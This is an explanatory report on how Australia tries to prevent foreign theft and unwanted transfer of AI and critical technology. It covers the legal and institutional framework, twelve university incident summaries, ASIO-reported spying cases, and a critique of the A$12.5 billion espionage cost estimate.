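# Preventing technology infiltration and exfiltration in Australian AI research and critical technology sectors

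## What is Australia trying to protect, and from whom?

Australian universities, research agencies and technology companies hold knowledge and equipment that foreign governments want. They share most of it willingly, by publishing research, selling technology and teaching students from abroad who later return home. Since 2017 Australian governments have added laws, funding conditions and voluntary guidelines to prevent knowledge from being taken by theft or deception, or from ending up in another country's weapons programme. Artificial intelligence (AI) is one of their main concerns, and many of the rules changed in 2026.

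Infiltration means placing or recruiting people inside an organisation, or getting into its computer network, in order to influence it or take from it. Exfiltration means taking technology, data or know-how out without permission by any route, such as through a hacked server, on a memory stick or in a suitcase. Infiltration often comes first, but either can happen without the other. An employee who joined in good faith can copy files on the last day of work, and a recruited professor can steer a research programme toward a foreign state's needs without ever taking a file.

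Foreign interference is covert, deceptive, corrupting or threatening activity that is carried out for a foreign power and harms Australia's interests. A foreign official who threatens a student's parents to keep the student quiet in class is interfering, whereas an ambassador who argues in public against an Australian policy is using open influence, which is legal.

*'How Is Research Dangerous?'*, by Walker-Munro and Young, defines the wider idea of research security as protecting research from misappropriation that damages national or economic security, from the breaches of research integrity that go with it, and from interference by foreign governments. Writing in 2025, they criticised Australian law and guidance for dealing only with interference, which left out hacking, staff exchanges, disputes over intellectual property and breaches of export controls. Official guidance has since begun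 to use broader terms. *Strengthening Research Security and National Security expectations*, a 2026 consultation paper from the Higher Education Standards Committee, treats protection from "theft, misuse, compromise and interference" as one problem that includes cyber security.

A dual-use technology has both civilian and military applications. Drone software that counts sheep, for example, can count armoured vehicles if it is trained on different images. This makes it hard to separate ordinary science from a security problem in AI. Suppose a group in Adelaide writes software that lets drones navigate without satellites. If it publishes a joint paper with a group in Seoul, and both universities know about the project, that is lawful collaboration. If a visiting researcher instead takes the unpublished code home under a loosely worded agreement, and the home institute gives it to a missile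 maker, that is an unwanted transfer. It may breach export controls, or it may be legal. Espionage involves secrecy and a foreign power that wants the result. In a July 2025 lecture, Mike Burgess, who heads the domestic intelligence agency, the Australian Security Intelligence Organisation (ASIO), gave the example of a visiting academic who filmed a restricted laboratory (Rintoul, *ASIO spy boss Mike Burgess warns espionage at 'unprecedented levels'*).

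Unwanted transfer is probably the hardest of these to police, because it looks like normal academic life while it is happening. The Higher Education Standards Committee notes that much of the risk arises outside formal agreements, through conferences, consulting, data sharing and collaborations that individual researchers start.

### The parts of AI know-how

Both what a thief or an unwelcome partner gains and the chance of repairing the damage depend on which part of an AI project they obtain.

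Foreign laboratories can read published results like anyone else, as the researchers intended. Unpublished methods and code are worth more. A paper describes what worked, but the files and notes behind it also record what failed, so someone who copies them can skip months of dead ends. The owner still has the originals and may not notice the copying. Once copied, the knowledge cannot be recovered, but the harm shrinks somewhat with time because, in such a fast-moving field, a clever method is often public or out of date within a year or two.

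Anyone who takes training data, the examples from which a model learns, can use it to build their own models. If the data describes patients or people's movements, its loss also exposes those people. That exposure is permanent, because a medical history cannot be replaced like a stolen card number.

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone who copies them can run the model without paying to train it and can retrain it to remove its safeguards. The makers cannot switch the copy off. A rival can also reproduce some of a model's abilities more slowly through distillation, which involves putting very large numbers of questions to the model, often through ordinary customer accounts, and training another model on the answers. The company can close those accounts, but the rival keeps the answers it has already collected. In September 2026, three US agencies (the National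 Security Agency, the FBI and the cyber security agency CISA) warned of Chinese distillation of American models, which they called "aggressive, malicious, and targeted", according to *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (Kelley, 2026).

Chips are more like ordinary property. Someone will notice a missing rack of processors, police can in principle recover it, and the hardware loses value every year. Until police recover it, whoever took it can use it to train and run models. A foreign customer can get much the same benefit by renting time on chips remotely. The provider can end that access within minutes but cannot take back any model the customer has already trained.

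The last part is skilled people, who know things nobody wrote down, such as why a training run fails partway through and what to try next. Stolen code can be close to useless without them. Researchers who take jobs overseas usually do so lawfully, and they take this knowledge with them. No government can make them give it back, although some do return, and Australia gains the same kind of knowledge when foreign researchers arrive.

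### What Australia holds

As far as public evidence shows, no Australian organisation trains frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. So Australia does not yet face a direct equivalent of the loss that most worries American laboratories, the theft of their best models' weights. The United States Studies Centre's *Sovereignty through managed dependence* describes Australia's reliance on the United States for frontier models and the hardware to train and run them as a structural fact, not a policy choice. The centre does not consider China a realistic alternative supplier for the uses that matter most.

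Australia's AI sector still has a good deal that could be taken. The National Artificial Intelligence Centre's *Australia's artificial intelligence ecosystem* (2025) found 1,533 AI companies, in a sample it does not present as complete. Of these, 1,121 are private, and 85% of the private ones employ fewer than 50 people. Firms of that size seldom have a security team. Many companies adapt AI to mining, health or business processes. Much of the sector depends on overseas foundation models (large general-purpose models that others adapt), though a growing number of firms and research teams build their own tools.

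Australia produced about 12,500 AI publications in 2024, or 1.9% of the world total. Its share was 2.6% in 2015. Output more than doubled in between, but the rest of the world grew faster. Patents rose from 170 to 629 a year over the same period. Across the decade there were nearly 23 publications for every patent, which the National Artificial Intelligence Centre reads as a commercial weakness. Most Australian AI research is published anyway, so security measures need to protect the work that has not yet been published or that its owners never meant to publish. Much of that work is in the public universities, which do most of the country's publicly funded research.

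The same analysis finds Australian AI research unusually specialised in veterinary science, dentistry, and the arts and humanities, which are unlikely to be priorities for a foreign intelligence service. An assessment by the Tech Policy Design Institute, an Australian research organisation, is more relevant. The institute consulted more than 250 experts and rated the country's "agency", its power to shape its own AI future, across 103 capabilities. Spatial Source's *Geospatial features strongly in Australian AI report* (2026) gives the ratings as very high in eight capabilities, high in another 58 and low in only two. One of the eight is developing computer-vision models, a dual-use skill. Five of the others are data collections: medical, geospatial, demographic, infrastructure, and environment and resources. If the institute is right, some of the most valuable AI assets Australia has to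 protect are data collections held by hospitals, mapping agencies and utilities rather than by AI laboratories.

Australian start-ups raised A$5.4 billion in 2025, and more than 60% of it went to companies that use AI "in some way", according to Austrade's *Australia's advantage in the age of AI*. Austrade is the government's trade and investment promotion agency, and "in some way" is a broad description, so the figure is little help in estimating how many of these firms have AI technology worth stealing. The government has also committed A$2.5 billion to AI innovation.

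Australia also has to protect technology it holds for others. Its data centres run on imported AI chips, and American cloud companies use some of them to serve foreign laboratories' models to Australian customers. The size of this holding is harder to state because the headline national statistics cover firms, papers, patents and job advertisements, but not processors. Where a foreign laboratory's model weights are stored on a server in Sydney, an intruder there could try to steal them. The model's owner, or the owner's government, can also withdraw it. In June 2026, Spatial Source noted a US ban on foreign use of the best models from the American company Anthropic. On 15 July, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called for Australia to design and make AI itself. The Perth USAsia Centre's *AI in Australia's interests* interpreted his speech as approval for home-grown ambitions. If Australia does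 develop its own AI, it will have more technology of its own to protect.

### The List of Critical Technologies

The government sets out which technologies matter in its List of Critical Technologies in the National Interest. The first version, in 2021, named 63 technologies in eight categories, according to iTnews' *Australia reveals its critical technologies of national interest*. After a public consultation in 2022, the government replaced it with a shorter list of broad fields. The government counts a technology as critical if it is already critical for Australia or could become so within ten years, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' report on the consultation, *List of Critical Technologies in the National Interest* (2023).

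There are seven fields:

- advanced manufacturing and materials, which includes the design and manufacture of semiconductors
- AI, with machine learning, language processing, and AI algorithms and hardware accelerators as its examples
- advanced information and communication technologies, including high-performance computing
- quantum technologies, such as quantum computers and sensors
- robots, drones and other autonomous systems, along with satellites and equipment for positioning, timing and sensing
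- biotechnologies, from synthetic biology to vaccines
- clean energy, both producing it and storing it.

AI know-how and hardware therefore fall under at least three headings. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *List of Critical Technologies in the National Interest* is meant to guide investment, attract talent and coordinate policy, and it states that the government will not use it "to regulate or control the technologies". It includes some fields because Australia is strong in them and others because Australia needs uninterrupted supply from abroad. A separate, legally binding document, the Defence and Strategic Goods List, sets out the goods, software and technology that need an export permit. Researchers can work in a critical field without handling anything on that second list.

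### From whom

Australian officials name some countries and hint at others. In his July 2025 lecture, Burgess called China, Russia and Iran "obvious candidates", as Rintoul reported. He also said Australians would be "genuinely shocked" by the number of countries involved, according to SBS's *A 'present, costly danger'*.

Only some of the accusations concern technology. China is the state that Burgess has most directly accused of taking it. In a November 2025 speech to the Lowy Institute, a Sydney think tank, he alleged widespread theft of intellectual property (Greene, *Mike Burgess*). The public case against Iran is mostly about violence and intimidation. In his annual threat assessment of 24 June 2026, reprinted in Gunaratna's *The changing Australian threat landscape* (2026), Burgess blamed Iran's Revolutionary Guard for arson attacks on Jewish sites in Sydney and Melbourne. Australia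 expelled Russian spies in 2022. North Korea comes up in the narrower setting of university research. *Australian Universities, and the Coming of Educational Counterintelligence*, from the Australian Institute of International Affairs, reports that in March 2026 the education minister, Jason Clare, repeatedly warned the foreign minister about research collaborations with Iran, Russia and North Korea.

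ASIO says that friendly countries spy on Australia too. In its May 2026 budget statement, it attributes "unprecedented levels of espionage" to a range of countries, "including some we consider friendly". In the June speech, Burgess said that AUKUS is the top target for some nations, including friendly ones. AUKUS is the security partnership of Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States, and its second part covers joint work on AI, quantum technology, undersea robotics and hypersonic weapons. Burgess did not name the friendly countries or say that any had targeted AI research in particular. Outsiders can seldom check such claims, and ASIO has to argue for its own budget. But if the claims are roughly right, a safeguard that looks only for links to three or four notorious states will miss some spies.

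### Who does what, and since when

ASIO investigates espionage and foreign interference, and vets people for the highest security clearances. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) collects foreign signals intelligence and advises on cyber security. ASD (2025) called state-sponsored hackers "a serious and growing threat" to governments, infrastructure and businesses. The Counter Foreign Interference Taskforce brings ASIO together with the Australian Federal Police and the financial intelligence agency to disrupt foreign interference operations. The Parliamentary Joint Committee on Intelligence and Security (PJCIS) reviews security laws and agencies.

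In research, the Australian Research Council (ARC) is the main public funder of non-medical university work. The University Foreign Interference Taskforce (UFIT), a joint body of government and universities, writes voluntary guidelines. The Department of Foreign Affairs and Trade runs the Foreign Arrangements Scheme, under which public universities report deals with foreign entities. The Department of Defence issues export permits. The Higher Education Standards Committee advises on the Threshold Standards, the minimum requirements a university or college must meet to stay registered.

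Most of these arrangements are less than ten years old. Walker-Munro and Young trace the early steps, and the Higher Education Standards Committee and the Australian Institute of International Affairs the recent ones:

- **2017:** ASIO describes foreign espionage as "extensive, unrelenting". In December the government introduces a bill on espionage and foreign interference.
- **2018:** The bill becomes law on 29 June, with new criminal offences.
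- **2019:** The government appoints a national coordinator against foreign interference and sets up UFIT with the universities.
- **2020:** Parliament creates the Foreign Arrangements Scheme.
- **2021:** UFIT issues the current version of its guidelines in November. The first critical technologies list appears.
- **2022:** The PJCIS reports in March that interference, censorship and intimidation are occurring on campuses.
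- **2024:** Parliament gives the education minister an express power to refuse ARC grants on security, defence or foreign relations grounds. It also tightens export controls.
- **2025:** The Independent National Security Legislation Monitor, a statutory reviewer, examines the 2018 offences.
- **2026:** The ARC publishes a Research Security Framework in May, and at about the same time the education minister refuses thirteen grants. The foreign minister, Penny Wong, then cancels two agreements with Chinese partners, one at the Australian National University and one at the University of Queensland. They are the first university agreements to fall under the 2020 law. She also introduces a bill that would let ASIO assess university deals in secret. Submissions close on 7 September on whether research security should become part of the Threshold Standards.

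## How has technology leaked, or nearly leaked, from Australian institutions?

Foreign states have taken Australian technology and secrets through visitors, recruited officials and hacked networks. Many of the known attempts failed, usually because a university refused or because the person approached told ASIO. The best evidence on universities is information on twelve incidents that Walker-Munro and Young obtained from the Department of Home Affairs. Public evidence on companies comes mainly from speeches by ASIO's Mike Burgess.

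### Twelve cases from Home Affairs

In 2021 the chief executive of Universities Australia, which represents the sector, could not give specific examples of foreign interference, and the media mocked her for it. Walker-Munro and Young looked for examples by sending Freedom of Information requests to the Countering Foreign Interference Coordination Centre, a unit of Home Affairs, for its records of research security incidents at Australian universities. The department supplied a set of case summaries. The incidents must all date from 2019 or later, because the centre did not exist before then. The published summaries name no university and almost no country.

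| Main concern | Cases | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Critical technology | 7 | Universities refused five proposals; one case came to a head only after the academic had left; the outcome of one is unclear |
| Pressure on speech, or on a foreign government's critics or minorities | 4 | A university refused one proposal; a lecturer gave in to students' demands; one group of students received support; the outcome of one is unknown |
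| Targeted phishing | 1 | Consultation with the researcher |

Most cases raised several threats. Eight involved foreign interference, six espionage, four transnational repression (a state intimidating or silencing people beyond its borders), and two talent recruitment programs. None of the seven technology summaries confirms that any technology left the country.

Walker-Munro and Young describe the six refusals as a "blanket no", a rejection with no attempt to manage the risk. They may be right, but a summary of a few lines cannot show whether a university first considered conditions, such as limiting a visitor to unclassified work in one building.

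### Visiting researchers and students

A visitor who intends to take technology needs the same things as an honest one: an Australian host, a letter to support the visa application and, on arrival, a desk, a network account and a door pass. The university therefore has to judge each request by what it can learn about the person, the home institution and whoever is paying. This is easiest before it sends the invitation.

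A foreign academic asked to spend a year at an Australian university as a "visiting academic" in cryptography, the science of keeping information secret, which would have given them access to Australian resources. The university refused because public sources rated the academic's home institution as high risk. Such checks can take little effort. For example, the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a Canberra think tank, has published a tracker of Chinese universities' defence links since 2019, though the summary of this case does not name the sources the university used. Nothing on record suggests that the academic personally had done or planned anything wrong, and much cryptography research is published in open journals. The institution's reputation was a reasonable ground for caution, but it is weak evidence of attempted theft.

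A foreign PhD student applied to spend two years in Australia studying metamaterials, on a scholarship from a foreign government. Metamaterials are engineered structures that bend light, radio waves or sound in ways ordinary materials do not, and they can be used in antennas and to hide objects from radar. The student's supervisor had received many grants linked to defence and intelligence. The student also asked the university not to mention any critical technologies in its letter of support. The university refused the visit and told the federal government about what it saw as an attempt to bypass visa scrutiny. The student may only have wanted to avoid a long wait, but agreeing to the request would have helped mislead visa officers, which was reason enough to refuse whatever the motive.

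Some warning signs only appear when someone compares applications. Several PhD students from the same research group asked to visit one university. Their group was at a foreign university with ties to the defence and aerospace sectors. Any one of the requests might have looked routine. Another case involved an academic whose work had possible military uses. A senior former colleague pressed the academic to accept a visiting PhD researcher from their home country. A foreign government would have paid for the visit, and the researcher's CV showed links to a university with strong military connections. Both universities refused the requests.

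The case whose outcome is unclear involved a foreign candidate for a joint PhD who worked for a government ministry. The candidate had appeared in state-controlled news items about military technology, including "killer robots" and the role of AI in assassinations, and was already studying for a PhD and a master's degree in two other countries. The last recorded step is an application to Defence for an export permit.

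According to Walker-Munro and Young, privacy law stops universities from telling each other what their checks found, so someone whom one university turns away can try another. Universities may share the information with government agencies, and Walker-Munro and Young suggest that the Home Affairs centre could act as a clearing house.

Checks at the invitation stage do not help once a visitor with bad intentions has arrived. A visiting academic with links to a foreign government broke into a restricted laboratory and filmed it. Burgess (2025), in *ASIO ASIC Annual Forum 2025*, did not name the university or the technology, or explain how the filming was discovered. Copying files usually leaves traces in a computer log, but filming leaves no trace unless a door record, a security camera or a colleague catches the person doing it.

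Members of an overseas delegation visiting a "sensitive Australian horticultural facility" snapped branches off a rare and valuable variety of fruit tree. *Spying at unprecedented levels* (Dziedzic, 2025) reports Burgess's account of the theft from his July 2025 lecture. He said the branches "almost certainly" allowed scientists in the other country to replicate two decades of Australian research. This is one of the few public cases in which Australia plainly lost the technology itself, and a host could have prevented it by watching the guests.

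### Undisclosed second jobs

A foreign university or company can gain access to Australian research by offering a second post to an academic at an Australian university and relying on them to keep it secret. The academic already has all the access that a visitor would have to request. Many academics hold second posts openly, but a university can only decide which work an academic may share with the second employer if it knows about the post.

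One of the twelve cases concerns an academic in a dual-use field who allegedly held posts at a university and a company in the same foreign country. The Australian university confirmed both allegations, but only after the academic had left. It then made annual disclosures compulsory for academic staff. A further investigation searched publications for signs of paid foreign appointments, and "a small number of staff" resigned.

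Publications are a good place to look for undisclosed foreign jobs because researchers normally list their employers on their papers, and a foreign university that pays for a professor wants the credit. The annual form is a weaker check because people who hide a job from their employer can also leave it off the form, although the omission makes it easier to discipline them later. This is the only one of the seven technology cases in which somebody clearly had both the access and the time to pass things on. It is not known whether the academic did so. The foreign posts may have involved only giving lectures and lending a name.

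The federal Education Department's guidance for universities gives a more clear-cut example, in which an Australian university dismisses a professor who studies drone swarms after discovering that the professor has joined a talent recruitment program and holds a post at a foreign military university. Walker-Munro and Young could not establish whether the department's examples really happened or officials wrote them to prompt discussion. They label all of them hypothetical, and none counts towards the twelve.

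A foreign intelligence service can also try to place its people in an organisation from the start. Dziedzic reported that one service directed several agents and their relatives to apply for Australian government jobs, some of them in national security agencies, to gain access to classified information. Burgess did not describe a similar scheme in a laboratory or an AI company, but the method would work there too, and most private employers check applicants far less thoroughly than a security agency does.

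### Offers of money or equipment

In the case most directly about AI, of the twelve, a foreign company offered to set up an exaflop AI supercomputer on an Australian university campus, with its own employees working there to maintain it. Several people with ties to their country's "military-industrial complex" had founded the company and ran it. The university refused the offer.

An exaflop is a billion billion calculations per second. Few publicly ranked computers have reached that speed on the standard scientific test. AI hardware suppliers often count less precise arithmetic, which makes the figure much easier to reach, and it is unclear from the summary which measure the company meant. On either measure, the offer would have tempted researchers who have to compete for computing time.

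Most of the risk came from the staff who would maintain the shared computer. Such staff usually have administrator accounts, which often let them read users' code, copy their data and trained models, and see who is working on what. The university would have granted that access itself for as long as the machine ran, so there would have been no break-in to detect. Encryption can hide some of the work from a computer's operators, but the university would have relied on the same company to set it up properly.

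The warning signs were in the company's ownership and management, which a university can check before signing anything. The university could also have asked to have its own technicians run the machine. That would have removed much of the danger, but the supplier could still have hidden something in the hardware or software. Nothing on record shows whether the university suggested using its own technicians, or whether the company would have agreed.

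Burgess said foreign companies with links to intelligence services have also tried to buy access to sensitive personal data sets and to collaborate with researchers on sensitive technologies. He did not say how many succeeded. Data collections are among Australia's strongest AI assets, so buying access to one could be worth more to a foreign company than stealing an algorithm, and it looks like ordinary commerce.

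Small gifts can also be a problem. Burgess (2025), in *ASIO Annual Threat Assessment 2025*, said that international counterparts had recently given some defence personnel gifts containing concealed surveillance devices. This method requires only a meeting and a recipient who feels it would be impolite to refuse.

### Approaches on professional networks

Spies also recruit on LinkedIn and similar sites, which is cheap and lets them work from their own country. In 2024 Burgess described a foreign intelligence team, which he called "the A-team", that targeted Australians with access to privileged information. Its officers claimed to work for companies that did not exist and offered well-paid consulting and trips abroad. Once a target was interested, they moved the conversation to encrypted apps and asked for inside information, according to International Intrigue's *Australia's spooks just dropped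 an explosive annual 'Threat Assessment'*.

The approach Burgess described in June 2026, in the speech Gunaratna reprinted, followed the same pattern. A spy posing as a consultant contacted an Australian official with a security clearance and paid for two reports on Australia's relations with its Pacific neighbours. She then offered money for inside information on AUKUS. She wanted to know how its first part, the submarine programme, was progressing, which technologies the second part covered, how much the governments were investing and how well they were getting on. The official became suspicious, reported the contact and handed the money to ASIO. ASIO officers borrowed the official's phone, rang the spy and told her to stop targeting Australians. They also complained directly to her service.

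Most of her questions were about politics and budgets, and only some were about technology. The official had already written two paid reports before the operation failed. Such reports may contain nothing secret, but they let a spy find out whether a person will work for money and meet a deadline, and they make the next request seem routine. The trick is easiest to notice when a client stops asking for analysis and starts asking for things that only an insider would know.

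A job applicant gave a consultancy details of past employment. The firm replied that it was especially interested in "exclusive information" and wanted the names of the applicant's AUKUS contacts. The applicant reported this to ASIO, which found that the firm was a cover for a foreign intelligence service, according to The Guardian's *Foreign spies are targeting defence employees working on Aukus, Asio boss reveals* (2025).

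Australians' online profiles make it easier for spies to find targets. On professional networking sites, about 7,000 Australians mention work in the defence sector, nearly 400 say they work on AUKUS and almost 2,500 advertise a security clearance, Dziedzic reported. Spies have used these sites to approach thousands of people, including academics, students and researchers. Burgess said the vast majority "resist, report or ignore" them, but ASIO can only count the approaches it knows about, and people who accept money have little reason to report it.

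Some recruitments succeed. In 2021 Burgess disclosed that foreign spies had recruited a government clearance holder with access to sensitive details of defence technology. ASIO cancelled the clearance and quietly removed the spies from Australia, as The Market Online reported. Another clearance holder gave a foreign service official documents on free trade negotiations, according to The Guardian. Neither report explains how the spies first made contact, so they may not have done so online.

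### Intrusion into computer networks

An intruder needs a working password or a flaw that nobody has fixed. A common way to get the password is spear phishing, sending a deceptive message tailored to one person. The remaining case from Home Affairs was a spear-phishing campaign against a researcher in maritime defence policy who had worked with the Royal Australian Navy. The main target may have been the researcher's contacts. There is no record of whether the messages worked.

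Companies have suffered the clearest losses. Burgess told business leaders about two in November 2025. In the first, hackers working for a foreign state broke into a major Australian exporter's network and stole commercially sensitive information, which gave that state a significant advantage in later contract negotiations. In the second, state hackers stole the blueprints of an Australian invention, and so many cheap copies followed that the inventor nearly went bankrupt. Burgess did not say that anyone stopped either theft. The exporter was harmed within one negotiation, so even a quick discovery might have been too late.

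Foreign spies had also targeted several defence companies within the past year, according to *ASIO boss confirms multiple defence industry companies targeted by foreign espionage*, Defence Connect's report on the July 2025 lecture.

In the June 2026 speech, Burgess described a case that ASIO found while the intruders were still active. State hackers had entered the network of a critical infrastructure company and taken the login details of active users, including the IT staff who protected the network. ASIO traced the hack to its source and helped the company repair the damage, work that was still under way at the time of the speech. Burgess believed the hackers were preparing for sabotage rather than theft, but intruders with IT staff's login details could also copy files while looking like ordinary administrators.

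In the same November speech, Burgess claimed that 99% of security incidents involve a known weakness with a known fix. He gave no data, so the figure is best read as "nearly all". If he is even roughly right, ordinary maintenance would stop many thefts that companies later blame on highly skilled attackers.

Walker-Munro and Young list cyber attacks since late 2022 on the Queensland University of Technology, the University of Wollongong, Western Sydney University and the Australian National University. The Queensland University of Technology attack affected more than 11,000 current and former staff and students. The list does not show that a foreign state was behind any of the attacks or that research was the target. Most detected cyber attacks come from criminals, activists and other non-state groups, according to the Australian Institute of Criminology's *The cost of espionage* (2025),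 so not every university breach should be counted as technology theft.

### What the record leaves out

The Home Affairs cases are a poor guide to successful theft because universities turned away most of the people and offers that worried them. Universities also cannot report thefts they never noticed. Some victims mistake espionage for normal research collaboration, and others stay silent to protect their reputations. The Australian Institute of Criminology believes that detected cases are a small fraction of the total, and that most detected operations were stopped or limited before they fully succeeded.

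Burgess's company stories tend to involve serious losses because he was trying to persuade executives to take security seriously, and a near-bankruptcy is more persuasive than a blocked email. The difference between the two sets of cases therefore doesn't show that universities are better defended than firms.

ASIO also chooses which cases to publicise with foreign spies in mind. The Strategist's *Many, varied audiences for ASIO's Annual Threat Assessment* (2026) describes the June speech as a warning to foreign services and a message to the clearance holders they target. The AUKUS case suits both purposes because the official did the right thing and the spy hung up. A theft that ASIO discovered too late to stop would be less useful, and publicising it might tell the thieves how much ASIO knows.

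ASIO's totals are just as hard to interpret. Burgess said in his July 2025 lecture that ASIO had disrupted 24 major espionage and foreign interference operations in the past three years, more than in the previous eight years combined. Noyes (2025), then ASIO's acting head, repeated the figure that December in *Senate Estimates opening statement* and added that there had been "many other interventions". A disruption need not involve an arrest. Burgess told a Senate committee in March 2025 that it can be an interview with the suspect, a search under warrant or compulsory questioning, and that letting suspects know ASIO is watching often has a "deafening effect" (quoted in Walker-Munro and Young).

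The 24 operations include interference in politics and in migrant communities, and ASIO has not said how many involved technology. The operations also do not show a steady rise. The Australian Institute of Criminology, drawing on ASIO's annual report, counts 12 major disruptions in 2022 and 11 in 2023, which is almost the whole three-year total. Unless ASIO says when the three years began, outsiders cannot tell whether the rate of disruptions rose or fell after 2023.

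None of the incidents described here is a confirmed theft of an AI model or its code. Few thieves may have tried, Australian organisations may have little of this kind to steal, or nobody may have noticed the thefts. The twelve university cases don't show which explanation is right, partly because they don't include a count of the visits, joint degrees and equipment offers that universities approved over the same years. Without that count, nobody can say how often a proposal turns out to be dangerous, or whether five refusals over technology were too many or too few.

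## How large is the loss, and how well is it measured?

Officials usually quote an estimate that espionage cost Australia A$12.5 billion in 2023–24, because nobody can work out a national loss from a few dozen anecdotes. Burgess announced the figure in his July 2025 lecture, and the Department of Defence (2025) repeated it that November in an article urging staff to be discreet about their work. The estimate comes from *The cost of espionage*, which Anthony Morgan and Alexandra Voce of the Australian Institute of Criminology, a government research body, wrote for ASIO. Most of the A$12.5 billion is probably spending on security rather than the value of anything stolen.

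### What the A$12.5 billion consists of

Morgan and Voce count a theft as espionage only if a foreign state was involved or stood to benefit. They leave out companies that steal from rivals for their own profit. Their evidence came from workshops with ASIO's experts, ASIO's case records, interviews with other agencies and published surveys. They give figures for six kinds of direct cost:

| Direct cost in 2023–24 | Estimate (A$ million) |
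|---|---|
| Intellectual property stolen from businesses | 1,248–1,901 |
| Intellectual property stolen from governments, non-profit bodies and universities | 413–628 |
| Other costs of cyber attacks on businesses | 762–1,194 |
| Other costs of cyber attacks on public universities | 10–15 |
| Malicious insiders in businesses | 267–325 |
| Malicious insiders in public universities | up to 25 |

These add up to between A$2.7 billion and A$4.1 billion. At the top of the ranges, stolen intellectual property makes up a fifth of the A$12.5 billion. The other costs of cyber attacks, such as repairs and lost sales, make up a tenth.

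The remaining A$8.4 billion or more covers attacks on federal agencies' networks and the cost of guarding against spies. The Australian Institute of Criminology does not itemise either, because it used classified data. The security costs include ASIO's investigations, staff vetting, part of the fees for foreign investment applications and universities' checks on foreign partners. They also include the income that universities lose when they turn away research students they consider too risky. Because the total includes security costs, it could rise if the government spent more on counter-espionage, even if thefts fell.

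For cyber security, the institute estimated what governments, businesses and universities spend, then asked experts what share to attribute to espionage. It has not published those shares, which could change the total substantially. Most organisations would need passwords, backups and software updates to protect against criminals even without foreign espionage.

At least two-thirds of the estimated annual loss of more than $12.5 billion has no public evidence to support it. The Strategist's approving article, *Espionage costs Australia more than $12.5 billion a year*, nevertheless says in its subtitle that ASIO "shows us the receipts".

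### How the institute priced stolen research

The estimate for research stolen from governments, non-profit bodies and universities takes four steps:

1. These organisations spent nearly A$20 billion on research and development in 2023–24.
2. The institute assumed that thieves of all kinds took 2.5% of this research, which had cost about A$500 million.
3. An earlier study found that each dollar of Australian research spending brings the economy A$3.50 in benefits. The institute assumed that Australia loses all of this when someone steals the research, which makes about A$1.75 billion.
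4. It attributed part of that loss to foreign states, using industry figures from Verizon, an American telecoms company that analyses data breaches. The state share works out at roughly 24% to 36%, or A$413 million to A$628 million.

The weakest number is the 2.5%. Morgan and Voce found no credible figure for the theft of research, so they used one for plagiarism. It came from a survey of nearly 400 journal editors, who had found plagiarised content in 2% to 5% of the papers submitted to them. Plagiarists publish what they copy, whereas spies usually want to keep it secret, so there is little reason to expect the two rates to match. The third step is also doubtful, because the owner of a copied file still has the original. An Australian hospital, for example, can go on using a treatment after someone in another country has stolen the method.

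| Assumptions | Resulting loss (A$ million) |
|---|---|
| As published: 2.5% stolen, all benefit lost | 413–628 |
| 2% stolen, all benefit lost | 330–502 |
| 5% stolen, all benefit lost | 826–1,256 |
| 2.5% stolen, half the benefit lost | 207–314 |

The "half" in the last row is an illustration, but the evidence gives no reason to prefer "all". Even the highest result would add only about 5% to the A$12.5 billion. Outsiders can test only the parts of the estimate that barely affect the total, because the part that makes up most of it is unpublished.

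The institute may also have attributed too small a share of attacks to states. For cyber attacks on public universities, it assumed that 13 universities had suffered a serious breach, that each breach cost A$4.6 million and that states were behind up to 24.3% of them, which gives A$14.5 million. Verizon attributes 17% of breaches worldwide to state espionage, but 34% in the Asia-Pacific. Using the Asia-Pacific rate would raise the estimate to about A$20 million.

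The largest item is intellectual property stolen from mining companies, at up to A$1.39 billion. The institute started from a finding that businesses with intellectual property rights are 1.6 times as profitable as those without, and assumed that theft reverses this advantage, which implies that a victim loses more than a third of its profit. But a mining company's profit depends mainly on the ore it owns and the price of that ore, and copying its files doesn't take these away.

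### Too high or too low?

The institute calls its total an underestimate, and some of what it leaves out is clearly important. The total excludes lost military advantage, government decisions that a foreign state has compromised, and most harm that appears after June 2024. It also excludes research partnerships that universities avoided and the extra cost of buying equipment from safer suppliers.

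Higginbottom (2025), in *ASIO's $12.5 billion espionage bill doesn't add up*, rejected the claim that the A$12.5 billion estimate is conservative. He pointed out that the institute presents the top of its ranges as costs, and that ASIO was both the client and a main source of data. Both criticisms are fair. He also objected to the institute's hypothetical scenarios, such as a week-long cyber attack costing A$5.9 billion, but the institute reports these separately as "prevented costs" and does not count them in the total. The total therefore leaves out real harms, but this does not mean that its figures for the harms it includes are too low.

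Austin (2026), of the Australia-China Relations Institute at the University of Technology Sydney, used a figure of about A$2.8 billion for the loss from stolen intellectual property and insiders, or about 0.1% of Australia's GDP (he wrote 0.001%, apparently a decimal-point error). He asked whether commercial espionage should be a lower priority for ASIO than terrorism or spying on defence, and complained that the institute offers no compelling case of serious damage.

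It does describe one large loss, in which state hackers allegedly stole pricing information and intellectual property in 2008 from a mining company operating in Australia. The company lost an estimated A$1.43 billion in revenue. In 2024 prices that is over A$2 billion, more than the institute's highest estimate for all intellectual property stolen from businesses in 2023–24. If a few large thefts cause most of the losses, one year's total is of little use in predicting the next year's.

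Other methods produce very different estimates. In 2014 the accounting firm PwC put trade secret theft at 1% to 3% of GDP in industrialised economies, by comparing it with crimes such as tax evasion and drug trafficking. Even 1% of Australia's GDP would be A$27 billion, more than ten times the institute's figure for stolen intellectual property. Morgan and Voce rightly call that approach crude, but their own also relies on rates taken from elsewhere. The public evidence supports a loss somewhere in the billions of dollars, but not a much more precise figure.

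### Strider's 6,000 papers

*From Innovation to Weaponization* (2026), by the American intelligence company Strider Technologies, identifies more than 6,000 scientific papers since 2020 that researchers at over 80 Australian organisations wrote with colleagues at institutions tied to China's military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA). It does not put a dollar value on this collaboration.

Strider counts a paper if at least one author works at an Australian organisation and at least one works at any of more than 50 listed Chinese institutions. It leaves out papers with 20 or more authors, because people on such large projects may have little to do with each other. It uses software with some human checking and accepts that there may be errors.

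The list includes the PLA's own research institutes, state-owned arms manufacturers and the "Seven Sons of National Defence", a group of universities with long-standing ties to the defence industry. The Seven Sons account for 5,243 of the 5,597 entries in Strider's table of the ten most frequent partners, or about 94%. Two PLA universities account for 248. (A paper with authors at two of the institutions may appear twice.)

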